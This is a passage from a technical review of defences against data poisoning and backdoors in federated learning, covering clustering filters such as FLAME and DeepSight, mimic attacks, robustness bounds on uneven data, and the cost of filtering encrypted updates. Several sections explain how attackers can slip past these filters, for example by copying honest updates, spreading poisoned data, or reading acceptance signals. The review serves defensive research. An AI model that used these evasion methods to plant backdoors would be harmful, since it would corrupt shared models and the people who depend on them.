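| 0.1 | 0.67 | 4.7 times | 100% |

Below an $\alpha$ of about 4.4, the typical honest client is further from the centre than the attacker. Weaker attacks can go undetected even when the data is more evenly distributed. A client that relabels 1.25% of its examples shifts its mix by 0.018, which is comparable to the spread among honest clients at $\alpha = 100$. This may help explain why DROPlet, which clusters updates with Ward linkage, failed on nearly even handwriting data at that poisoning rate.

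Differences in the inputs affect the weight gradients. Li and colleagues give the example of parked cars that are covered in snow in some clients' photos. Two clients with the same mix of classes start with the same average bias gradients, but their weight gradients can be almost at right angles if snowy and clear photos activate different features. This is because the weight gradient for each class is a multiple of the image's features. Li and colleagues regard the mix of classes as the main source of non-IID data and vary only that in their experiments.

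Dataset size affects both the length and the direction of an update. If clients make the same number of passes in batches of the same size, one with 4,000 examples takes 16 times as many training steps as one with 250, and its update can be up to 16 times as long. The smaller client's update also has a noisier direction. Suppose all clients draw from the same distribution, and the squared length of the sampling noise is $1{,}000/n$ times that of the shared signal for a client with $n$ examples. The expected cosine distances are then roughly 0.2 between two large clients, 0.6 between a large one and a small one, and 0.8 between two small ones. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.3 would group the large clients and leave every small one unassigned, even though their data is not unusual.

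### Ten clients in three groups

Suppose the seven honest clients in the ten-client example hold two kinds of data. H1 to H4 send updates at 0°, 6°, 13° and 21°, and H5 to H7 send updates at 80°, 87° and 95°. All updates have the same length. The table shows which clients the server accepts for different positions of the three attackers. In every row, the server accepts the same clients whether it runs two-cluster k-means and keeps the larger cluster or runs HDBSCAN with its single-cluster option on. HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is six, except in the first row, where it is four because there are only seven clients.

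| Attackers | Accepted | Honest clients lost | Malicious share of accepted clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H1–H4 | H5–H7 | 0% |
| 140°, 145°, 151° | H5–H7, M1–M3 | H1–H4 | 50% |
| −40°, −45°, −51° | H1–H4, M1–M3 | H5–H7 | 43% |
| 223°, 228°, 234° | H1–H7 | None | 0% |
| All at 87°, copying H6 | H5–H7, M1–M3 | H1–H4 | 50% |

Honest clients outnumber attackers in every row, but neither of the two honest groups is a majority of the ten clients. Each method therefore forms its large cluster from the two closest of the three groups. Attackers can join that cluster by sending updates that are closer to one honest group than the two honest groups are to each other.

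In the last row, the attackers cause the server to reject four honest clients by sending exact copies of an honest update. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, call this a mimic attack. They tested it on MNIST with five of 25 clients malicious and each honest client holding only some of the digits. Plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, and Krum reached 37.3%. The attack did little damage to Krum on IID data, where each honest client's data resembles the data as a whole.

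PCA has a similar problem. With no attackers, its first component runs between the two honest groups, and H5 to H7 lie further from the mean because there are fewer of them. A filter that rejects the updates with the highest squared scores would reject these three first.

A few trusted clients don't necessarily solve this. In EnCAgg, by Zhang and colleagues, if all the trusted clients are among H1 to H4, the second clustering could recover a single honest outlier, but H5 to H7 form their own cluster, which the server discards. GShield, by Sameera and colleagues, learns its profile of normal updates from the dominant cluster in the first rounds, so it would also exclude H5 to H7.

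### Rare data and altered data can look identical

No filter that sees only updates can always distinguish an honest client with rare data from a malicious one with altered data. Suppose two clients each train on the same image, a vertical stroke with a short bar at the top, labelled as a 1. The honest client's label is correct because its user writes 1s this way, but the malicious client took an image of a 7 and changed its label. If the rest of their data is the same, and both train as instructed with the same random choices, they send identical updates.

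For example, suppose the model has a single parameter $x$, and each client's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x - a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the value that best fits its data. Seven clients have $a_i = 0$ and three have $a_i = 1$. If all ten are honest, the best $x$ is 0.3, the average over all clients. If the three are malicious, the best $x$ is 0, which the server gets by rejecting them. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose the same $x$. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is 0.15, which is off by 0.15 either way.

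More generally, let a fraction $\delta$ of clients prefer a value that is $D$ away from everyone else's. If they are honest, the variance of the clients' gradients is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$. The two possible answers are $\delta D$ apart, so the server must be off by at least $\delta D/2$ in one of the two cases. The excess loss in that case is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\delta D}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{8(1-\delta)} .$$

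Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for every optimisation algorithm. For any algorithm ALG, there are $n$ loss functions, at least $(1-\delta)n$ of them belonging to honest clients, for which

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{ALG}) - f^\star] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\text{ALG})\|^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2).$$

Here $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients and $f^\star$ is its minimum. $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". The honest loss functions are 1-smooth, so their gradients change no faster than the parameters, and $\mu$-strongly convex, so they curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$. The honest gradients differ from their average by at most $\zeta^2$ in mean square. The bound doesn't depend on the number of gradients the server receives, so more training doesn't help.

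The bound describes the worst case and concerns overall loss, so it doesn't directly limit how well a server can block a particular backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues also show how a stronger assumption avoids it. Suppose the differences between honest gradients shrink along with their average:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_j - \nabla f\|^2 \le B^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2 .$$

At the optimum, the right-hand side is zero, so every honest client's gradient must be zero. This can happen when the model has enough parameters to fit all the clients' data at once. Honest updates then become more similar as training continues, which makes attackers easier to spot. Training can reach the true optimum if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the error of the server's averaging rule.

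Karimireddy and colleagues think models in realistic settings typically have enough parameters to fit all the clients' data, but their condition on $B$ is strict. With 20% of clients malicious and $c = 1$, $B^2$ has to be below about 0.08. Honest updates are sometimes nearly at right angles to one another. If 20 honest clients had gradients of equal length at exactly right angles, $B^2$ would be 19, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them even if the model could eventually fit all their data.

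### Tests on uneven data

In the FLAME paper, Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of each client's CIFAR-10 images that came from one class, from 0% to 100%, and attacked with constrain-and-scale. The filter caught every malicious update when the share was low, but not when it was high. Backdoor accuracy still stayed at 0% at every share. Main-task accuracy was 91.9% when 60% of each client's images came from one class and 91.0% when all of them did.

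Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to stronger noise, which they say FLAME added because its filter had missed some attackers. But FLAME sets the noise level to a fixed multiple of the median length of all the updates, including those the filter rejects, so missing an attacker can't by itself raise the noise. Longer updates from honest clients with data from only one class could have raised it.

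The drop of 0.9 points could also be larger for some clients than for others. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so losing 9 points on one class would lower overall accuracy by 0.9 points. The test also covers only one round, close to convergence, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why the loss was small. A model that has already learned a class won't forget it in one round, so the test doesn't show what happens if the filter rejects the same clients throughout training.

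They also tested FLAME against a projected-gradient attack with an edge-case backdoor across a range of Dirichlet $\alpha$, and it stopped the attack at every value. But in Ye and colleagues' tests, FLAME failed against the distributed backdoor when the data was very uneven, so its success depends on the attack.

Evaluations usually report backdoor and main-task accuracy, but false-positive rates across a range of $\alpha$ would show more directly how many honest clients a filter rejects. In the FLAegis tests, the filter rejected about a fifth of honest clients when there was no attack, but the tests don't show how that rate changes as the data become more uneven.

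Label flipping is also harder to stop when data are uneven. *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues, reached this conclusion in tests with 20 clients. Li and colleagues had five of 20 clients relabel 5s as 8s in MNIST, and found that existing robust rules performed similarly on IID data but lost their robustness on non-IID data.

FoolsGold penalises clients with similar updates, so it works better when honest clients differ. In tests by Rieger and colleagues, it made no errors on Reddit posts, where each client is a different person. On device traffic, which is partly IID, only 32.7% of the clients it rejected were malicious, and backdoor accuracy was 100%. An operator therefore needs some idea of how much honest clients differ before choosing a filter.

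### Repeated rejection

A client rejected in one round loses little if the server accepts it in the next. But if the server rejected the client because of its data, it is likely to do so again, and the shared model never learns from those data.

In the one-parameter example, suppose four honest clients prefer 0, three prefer 1, and there are no attackers. Averaging all seven gives $x = 0.43$, with an average loss of 0.09 in the larger group and 0.16 in the smaller one. If the server always rejects the smaller group, $x$ moves to 0, so the larger group's loss falls to 0 and the smaller group's rises to 0.5.

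The larger group's updates also shrink to zero, while the smaller group's grow from 0.57 to 1. If the server clips updates to the median length, as FLAME does, the limit falls to zero because four of the seven updates shrink to zero. The smaller group then can't pull the model back, even if the filter accepts its updates again.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured a similar effect on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers. In the uneven version, each digit had a fraction as many examples as the one before. Krum and the two medians are robust averaging rules, not clustering filters, but they also give unusual updates little or no influence. The last column shows results with bucketing, in which the server first averages the updates in random pairs.

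| Rule | IID | Uneven | Uneven, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |

Karimireddy and colleagues report that an accuracy of 80% to 90% corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. If each digit were half as common as the one before, the first three would make up 88% of the data, so a model that never recognised the other seven could still reach that accuracy. An evaluation has to report accuracy by class or by client to detect this kind of harm.

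Bucketing works because each pair's average is more typical than a single client's update. But one malicious client can spoil a whole pair, so bucketing in pairs can double the malicious fraction. If ten clients are paired at random, three attackers have a two-thirds chance of landing in different pairs and affecting three of the five averages. By the bucketing paper's formula for bucket size, a server that expects 30% of clients to be malicious shouldn't average updates in groups. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the differences between honest inputs only on average, so attackers can do the most damage in rounds where the random pairing doesn't reduce them.

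### Accepting several clusters and judging each

Rieger and colleagues designed DeepSight to keep honest clients with unusual data. The server can accept any number of clusters, or all of them, and judges each by signs of how its members trained:

1. For each class, add up the absolute changes to the weights and bias of its output. Square each total and divide it by the sum of the squares, which removes the effect of boosting.
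2. Count the classes whose result exceeds a threshold. This is 1% of the client's largest result, or $1/P$ of it if there are fewer than 100 classes, where $P$ is the number of classes.
3. Label the client suspicious if its count is below half the median count in the round. A low count suggests that the client trained on only a few labels.
4. Cluster the clients separately by their changes to the output biases, their results from the first step, and their models' outputs on random inputs. Combine these clusterings by how often each pair of clients ends up together, and cluster once more.
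5. Keep every cluster in which fewer than a third of the clients are suspicious.

The server then clips the accepted updates to the median length. Because the server decides by vote which updates to accept, mislabelling one client isn't enough to get its update accepted or rejected. Rieger and colleagues set the threshold at a third because they expect the server to miss malicious clients more often than it mislabels honest ones.

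DeepSight doesn't need clean data or an estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes that honest clients train on more varied labels than attackers do. This assumption can fail if honest clients have only a few classes each. In a ten-class task early in training, an honest client with an even mix of classes changes all ten outputs by similar small amounts, so its count is about 10. An honest client with two equally common classes has a count of about 2. An attacker that has an even mix but fills half its dataset with examples carrying the target label has a count of about 1.

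If H1 to H4 have even mixes and H5 to H7 have two classes each, the counts are four 10s, three 2s and three 1s. The median is 2, so the boundary, which is half the median, is 1. Under the rule in the paper's text, the server rejects only clients with counts below the boundary, so it would accept all three attackers. If the server followed the pseudocode, it would also reject clients with counts equal to the boundary, which would remove the attackers and keep all seven honest clients.

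If H5 also has an even mix, the median rises to 6 and the boundary to 3, so the server labels H6, H7 and the attackers suspicious. It rejects H6 and H7 if they form their own cluster. Rieger and colleagues note that an honest majority keeps the median from falling below the lowest honest count, but this gives little protection when the lowest honest count is close to the attackers'.

In the main tests, DeepSight made no mistakes on Reddit posts or device traffic. Its main-task accuracy on Reddit was 22.6%, the same as without an attack, while FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, reached 21.7%. DeepSight is well suited to detecting the Reddit backdoor because ordinary posts use a vocabulary of 50,000 words, while the attackers concentrated on a few.

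Attackers can hide from the filter by making their data more varied. Rieger and colleagues tested this on device traffic, with attackers trying to make the model accept traffic from several phases of the Mirai malware at once. The table shows average backdoor accuracy across nine device types.

| Mirai phases | No defence | Filter only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
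| 2 | 80.3% | 7.4% | 56.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 41.5% | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 30.4% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 42.9% | 11.5% | 1.1% |

With 13 phases, the filter alone made almost no difference, but the backdoor was also harder to train into the model, and clipping removed most of it. Poisoning less data had a similar effect. The filter caught no attackers when 5% of their data was poisoned and missed six of 25 when 8% or 10% was, but the full defence kept backdoor accuracy at 0%. These results are good evidence that the full defence works on device traffic, but not that the filter recognises every malicious cluster.

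Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who froze the output layer, which would leave the first step with nothing to measure. Even with 90% of the data poisoned and up to 100,000 training passes, the attackers' model didn't learn the backdoor. A larger network might have more capacity to learn it in the earlier layers.

In the final round, the server averages each cluster separately, including the ones it rejected, and returns each result to that cluster's members. A rejected honest group therefore gets a model trained partly on its own data, but until then the shared model is trained without that group's updates.

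### A separate model for each kind of data

*Clustered Federated Learning* gives groups of clients their own models during training. The server first trains one model for all clients until the model stops improving. If individual clients' gradients are still large at that point, the gradients must point in different directions, and the server checks whether to split the clients into groups.

To split the clients into two groups, the server starts with each client in its own group and joins clients in order of cosine similarity, most similar first, until two groups remain. This minimizes the highest similarity between any client in one group and any client in the other. If the groups are different enough, the server trains a separate model for each and repeats the procedure within each group.

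If the ten clients' updates were at the angles in the second row of the earlier table, the first split would separate H1 to H4 from the other six clients, and a second would separate H5 to H7 from the attackers. The updates would point in different directions at the stopping point, where they cancel out, but the example shows why one split may not be enough. Both groups continue training after the first split, so the server doesn't lose an honest group at that step, as it would with a two-cluster filter.

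*Fair Selection of Edge Nodes to Participate in Clustered Federated Multitask Learning* (2023) directly states the method's assumption that clients can be divided into groups within which the usual assumption of federated learning holds, so that one model suits everyone in a group. Real clients may differ by degrees instead of falling into such groups. With smaller groups, each model fits its users better but has less data to learn from. The server also has to choose how large the remaining gradients must be, and how different the groups must be, before it splits them.

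As in MUDGUARD, separate models confine attackers who form their own group, but here attackers can influence the shared model until the first split. Attackers also need fewer clients to control a small group than to control the whole federation. If 100 honest clients form ten equal groups, ten attackers who imitate one group's data make up half of that group but only 9% of all clients. The damage stays within that group but could be severe for its honest clients.

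### Scoring clients by class accuracy

Honest Score, by Li and colleagues, tackles label flipping on non-IID data by giving the server more information. The server collects a clean dataset with the same number of examples from every class and tests the global model on it. Classes with low accuracy get a high risk value. The server then tests each client's model and calculates

$$\text{HS}_i = \sum_c r_c\,A_{i,c},$$

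where $r_c$ is the risk of class $c$ and $A_{i,c}$ is client $i$'s accuracy on it. It averages only a fixed percentage of clients with the highest scores. Li and colleagues report that this defended MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at several degrees of unevenness and against several ways of flipping labels.

The score measures how useful a client's model is for the weakest classes, not whether the client is honest. Suppose the global model is 95% accurate on 8s and 60% accurate on 5s. If risk is one minus accuracy, the risks are 0.05 and 0.40. An honest client with both digits has a model that is 95% accurate on 8s and 75% accurate on 5s, so it scores 0.35. An attacker that relabels 5s as 8s has a model that is 98% accurate on 8s and 10% accurate on 5s, so it scores 0.09. An honest client without any 5s could have the same accuracies as the attacker, because nothing in its local training preserves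 the model's ability to recognise them. The server would give both clients a score of 0.09 and might reject both.

This could happen without an attack. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 5s had the lowest accuracy, around 60%, even when every client was honest, and the model often mistook them for 8s. The score would therefore favour clients with many 5s from the start. Because the server accepts a fixed percentage of clients, it would also reject some honest ones in every round without an attack.

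An attacker could target a class the model currently recognises well. If accuracy on 1s is 98%, the risk for that class is 0.02, so a client that gets every 1 wrong loses only about 0.02 from its score. The risk rises once the attack begins to work, but the attacker can then switch to another class. A backdoor that leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged wouldn't lower the client's score at all.

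## Computing cost and filtering of encrypted updates

To compare updates, the server has to be able to read every one of them. The comparison takes little computing time on an ordinary server, but it takes much more when clients encrypt their updates, because multiplying encrypted numbers requires far more computation than multiplying plain ones.

### The cost of each step

Calculating the cosine distance between two clients' updates requires their dot product, which takes one multiplication per parameter. With $n$ clients there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so for $d$ parameters the number of multiplications grows as $n^2 d$. The table shows the computation in one round of FLAME with 100 clients and the Reddit model's 20 million parameters.

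| Step | Operations | 100 clients, 20 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of all updates | $nd$ | 2 billion |
| Dot products of all pairs | $n(n-1)d/2$ | 99 billion |
| Clustering the finished distances | about $n^2$ | about 10,000 |
| Clipping | up to $nd$ | up to 2 billion |
| Averaging | up to $nd$ | up to 2 billion |
| Noise | $d$ | 20 million |

The dot products make up about 94% of the total. Doubling the number of clients would quadruple the dot-product operations, and doubling the number of parameters would double them. Clustering the finished distances takes almost no computation, however large the model. A processor that does 100 billion multiplications a second would need about a second for the whole round.

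K-means on whole updates compares each client's update with two centres instead of with every other update. Each pass takes 4 billion multiplications, so 25 passes take about as many as one table of pairwise distances.

Comparing only one layer of each update reduces the computation in proportion to the number of parameters left out. A last layer with 128 features and ten outputs has 1,280 weights, so comparing 100 clients pairwise takes only 6.3 million multiplications. The reduction is smaller for the Reddit model because its output layer has a row for each of 50,000 words. If each row has 200 weights, that layer contains half the model's parameters.

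Random projection to $k$ dimensions reduces the comparisons to about $n^2k/2$ multiplications, but the projection itself takes $ndk$ if every entry of the random matrix is nonzero. Projection therefore saves work only when $k$ is less than about half the number of clients. The bound proved by Zuo and colleagues requires about 8,000 dimensions for 100 clients, even with an error of 50%. Projecting the Reddit updates would then take 16 trillion multiplications, 160 times as many as comparing them directly.

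### Secure aggregation hides what the filter needs

Clients have good reason to hide their updates from the server. In the FLAME paper, Nguyen and colleagues list attacks in which a curious server uses a local model to find out whether a client's data includes a particular record, or what share of it belongs to each class. The server can also link what it learns to a specific client, which is harder with the global model.

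Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the first practical protocol, SecAgg, published by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example the pairs have agreed on masks of 5, 2 and −4:

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
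| 1, honest | 0.1 | +5, +2 | 7.1 |
| 2, honest | 0.1 | −5, −4 | −8.9 |
| 3, malicious | −2.0 | −2, +4 | 0.0 |
| Sum | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

The masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum, but the numbers it receives say nothing about which client is unusual.

If a client drops out partway through, its masks no longer cancel. The server can rebuild those masks from pieces of the client's secret seed, which the other clients hold. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), SecAgg withstands $T$ colluding clients and $D$ dropouts among $N$ clients as long as $N - D > T$. If 30 of 100 clients collude, up to 69 could drop out.

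A filter can't work on the sum alone, because it has nothing to compare and no way to remove one client's contribution. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any parameters. Recent systems still limit the server to the sum. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), the server should learn only the aggregate from the clients that complete the round.

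Some protocols make each client prove that the length of its masked update is below a limit. This stops boosted updates, but a reversed update of normal length still passes. To compare the directions of the updates, the servers have to compute on them while they are masked.

### FLAME on secret shares

The encrypted version of FLAME uses two servers run by parties that don't collude. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking shares that add up to the true value, such as 7.3 and −7.2 for 0.1, and sends one to each server. The servers can add hidden values without communicating, since each adds its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

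The servers compute the distances, clustering, clipping and average on shares. They use DBSCAN instead of HDBSCAN because building HDBSCAN's spanning tree on shares would take a great deal of computation. The substitution helped on CIFAR-10, where the encrypted filter removed every malicious model while the unencrypted one accepted a few.

Nguyen and colleagues measured 22,082 seconds of server time, or about six hours, for one round of the Reddit model with 100 clients. In their tests, encryption made the computation up to a thousand times slower. They consider this acceptable because phones are often offline, so the servers could compute while waiting for them. But clients can't start the next round until they have the new global model. At six hours each, 100 rounds would take 25 days.

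The two servers in the test were on a local network with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. Servers that belong to independent organisations would probably be further apart, which would slow every exchange of messages.

### The Karlsruhe measurements

A newer implementation shows which step takes the time. Yordanov (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built FLAME with a protocol that also detects servers tampering with the computation. He ran it on one laptop with a simulated network delay of one millisecond. These are the results for 100,000 parameters, after preprocessing:

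| Clients | Total time | Cosine similarity | Total data sent | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 s | 1.5 s | 379 MB | 320 MB |
| 30 | 21.7 s | 14.8 s | 3,048 MB | 2,881 MB |
| 50 | 52.5 s | 41.1 s | 8,283 MB | 8,002 MB |

With 50 clients, computing cosine similarity accounted for 78% of the time and 97% of the traffic. DBSCAN took 0.05 seconds, adding noise took 0.11 and clipping took 0.86. Yordanov also ran AlphaFL, a secure-aggregation system that checks the length of updates but doesn't compare them with one another. With 40 clients, AlphaFL took 9 seconds in total and FLAME took 39.

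The cosine computation sends almost exactly $32n^2d$ bytes for $n$ clients and $d$ parameters. This suggests that the code computes every pair twice and compares each client with itself, so it could probably be made about twice as efficient. At the measured rates, a round with 100 clients and 20 million parameters would take about nine hours and send 6.4 terabytes. That time is roughly in line with the original FLAME timing.

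The protocol requires more computation than the measurements show, because they leave out most of the preprocessing. The protocol uses up prepared sets of random numbers as it multiplies, and producing these sets is the most computationally demanding part. Fifty clients with 100,000 parameters would need about 250 million sets for each round.

Yordanov didn't test the defence against attacks, because the original paper had already done so. However, his filter may accept different clients from FLAME's. He sets DBSCAN's minimum number of points to a majority of the clients, so under the usual definition each core point must have a majority of clients within its radius. FLAME requires only that the whole cluster contain a majority.

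He suggests comparing only some pairs, selected layers or a low-rank version of the updates. MUDGUARD, which also clusters hidden updates, saves work by comparing only their signs. Random projection looks more promising here than on an ordinary server, because each server can project its own shares without exchanging messages. By the traffic formula, reducing 20 million parameters to 8,000 dimensions would cut traffic from 6.4 terabytes to 2.6 gigabytes. The servers would have to choose the random matrix after receiving the updates, or attackers could hide their changes in directions that the matrix discards.

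He also suggests computing the similarities inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that the server's owner can't read. This would run at close to normal speed, but clients would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### SRFed

Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, avoids pairwise comparisons by comparing each client only with the global model. The clients use functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key compute one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. A round works as follows:

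1. Each client encrypts every parameter of its local model. It also sends the server one key per layer, which allows only a dot product with that layer of the global model.
2. For each layer $l$, the server computes the projection
$$V_i^{(l)} = \frac{W_i^{(l)} \cdot G^{(l)}}{\|G^{(l)}\|}.$$
3. It runs k-means on the clients' lists of projections and measures how similar the members of each cluster are to its centre, by cosine similarity. It rejects the cluster with the lowest average.
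4. It tells the clients which of them it accepted. They send back partial keys, which together let the server decrypt only the average of the accepted models.

The number of multiplications grows as $nd$ instead of $n^2d$. But the partial keys work only if every client responds, so a single malicious client could stall the round by withholding its key.

The projections also discard almost everything about a model. The MNIST network has four layers with parameters, so the server judges each client on four numbers. An attacker could train a backdoor while keeping those numbers normal. Any change orthogonal to the global model's layers doesn't affect them.

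Lu states that SRFed is robust if most clients are honest. However, an honest majority isn't enough, because the rejection rule doesn't depend on cluster size. Suppose k-means separates honest clients with varied projections from a few attackers who all send the same model. The attackers' cluster has a perfect similarity of 1, so the server rejects the honest clients. The proof excludes this case by assuming that malicious models are less similar to their cluster's centre than honest ones are.

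The rule did well against attackers who flipped labels and otherwise trained normally. In a test on very uneven MNIST data (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.2$) where half of the 20 clients relabelled 0s as 4s, the model recognised 70% of 0s, compared with almost none under the other defences. On equally uneven CIFAR-10 data, SRFed also lost accuracy on the attacked class as the number of attackers rose.

Lu measured the computation needed for a full training run on MNIST with no attackers. ShieldFL filters updates under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. ESB-FL encrypts updates but does not filter them.

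| Hours spent on | SRFed | ShieldFL | ESB-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training and encryption | 19.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| Filtering and averaging | 9.1 | 52.0 | 31.4 |
| Communication | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 28.7 | 67.7 | 36.7 |

These totals appear to be sums of the clients' times, as if the clients had worked one after another. Encrypting one model took SRFed 28.4 seconds, or 15.8 hours for 20 clients over 100 rounds. Subtracting this from SRFed's total leaves 3.75 hours for training, the same as for the other two systems. If the clients worked in parallel, SRFed would take about 10 hours, compared with 54 for ShieldFL and 32 for ESB-FL, so its advantage would be larger than reported.

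Upload size would still be a problem for a large model. Encryption of this type commonly uses a 2,048-bit modulus, which turns each parameter into 4,096 bits. With a model of 20 million parameters, each client would have to upload about 10 gigabytes per round.

### What each scheme still reveals

| Scheme | What the server or servers learn | What protects the updates |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | The sum of the updates | A limit on how many clients collude |
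| Encrypted FLAME | The new global model | The two servers follow the protocol and don't collude |
| Yordanov's full version | The new global model | At least one server is honest |
| Yordanov's "leaky" version | The same, plus every update's length and all cosine distances | At least one server is honest, and no server colludes with a client |
| SRFed | Each client's layer projections, which clients it accepted, and the global model with a small constant added | The server follows the protocol and doesn't collude with clients |

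Yordanov built the leaky version to save time, but with 50 clients it reduced the total only from 55.0 to 53.1 seconds. He concluded that the saving wasn't worth the loss of privacy. The lengths and cosines together give the dot product of every pair of updates, which shows the server which clients hold similar data. If a malicious client working with the server sends an update with a single nonzero entry, its dot product with another client's update reveals the other client's value for that parameter.

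In SRFed, clients add the same constant to every parameter in all but the last round, but this gives the global model little protection. Near convergence, successive global models barely differ, so the server could estimate the constant by averaging the difference between the last two. It could then subtract the constant from all the earlier global models, although the clients' own models would stay encrypted.

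In SRFed, every client also learns which clients the server accepted. Attackers can therefore see each round whether the filter rejected their updates, and adjust them until they are accepted.

If the servers never learn which clients they rejected, the operator also can't exclude repeat attackers or notice that the filter keeps rejecting the same honest clients. To make this possible, the servers could reveal one bit per client, accepted or rejected, to the operator alone, without exposing the distances behind the decision.
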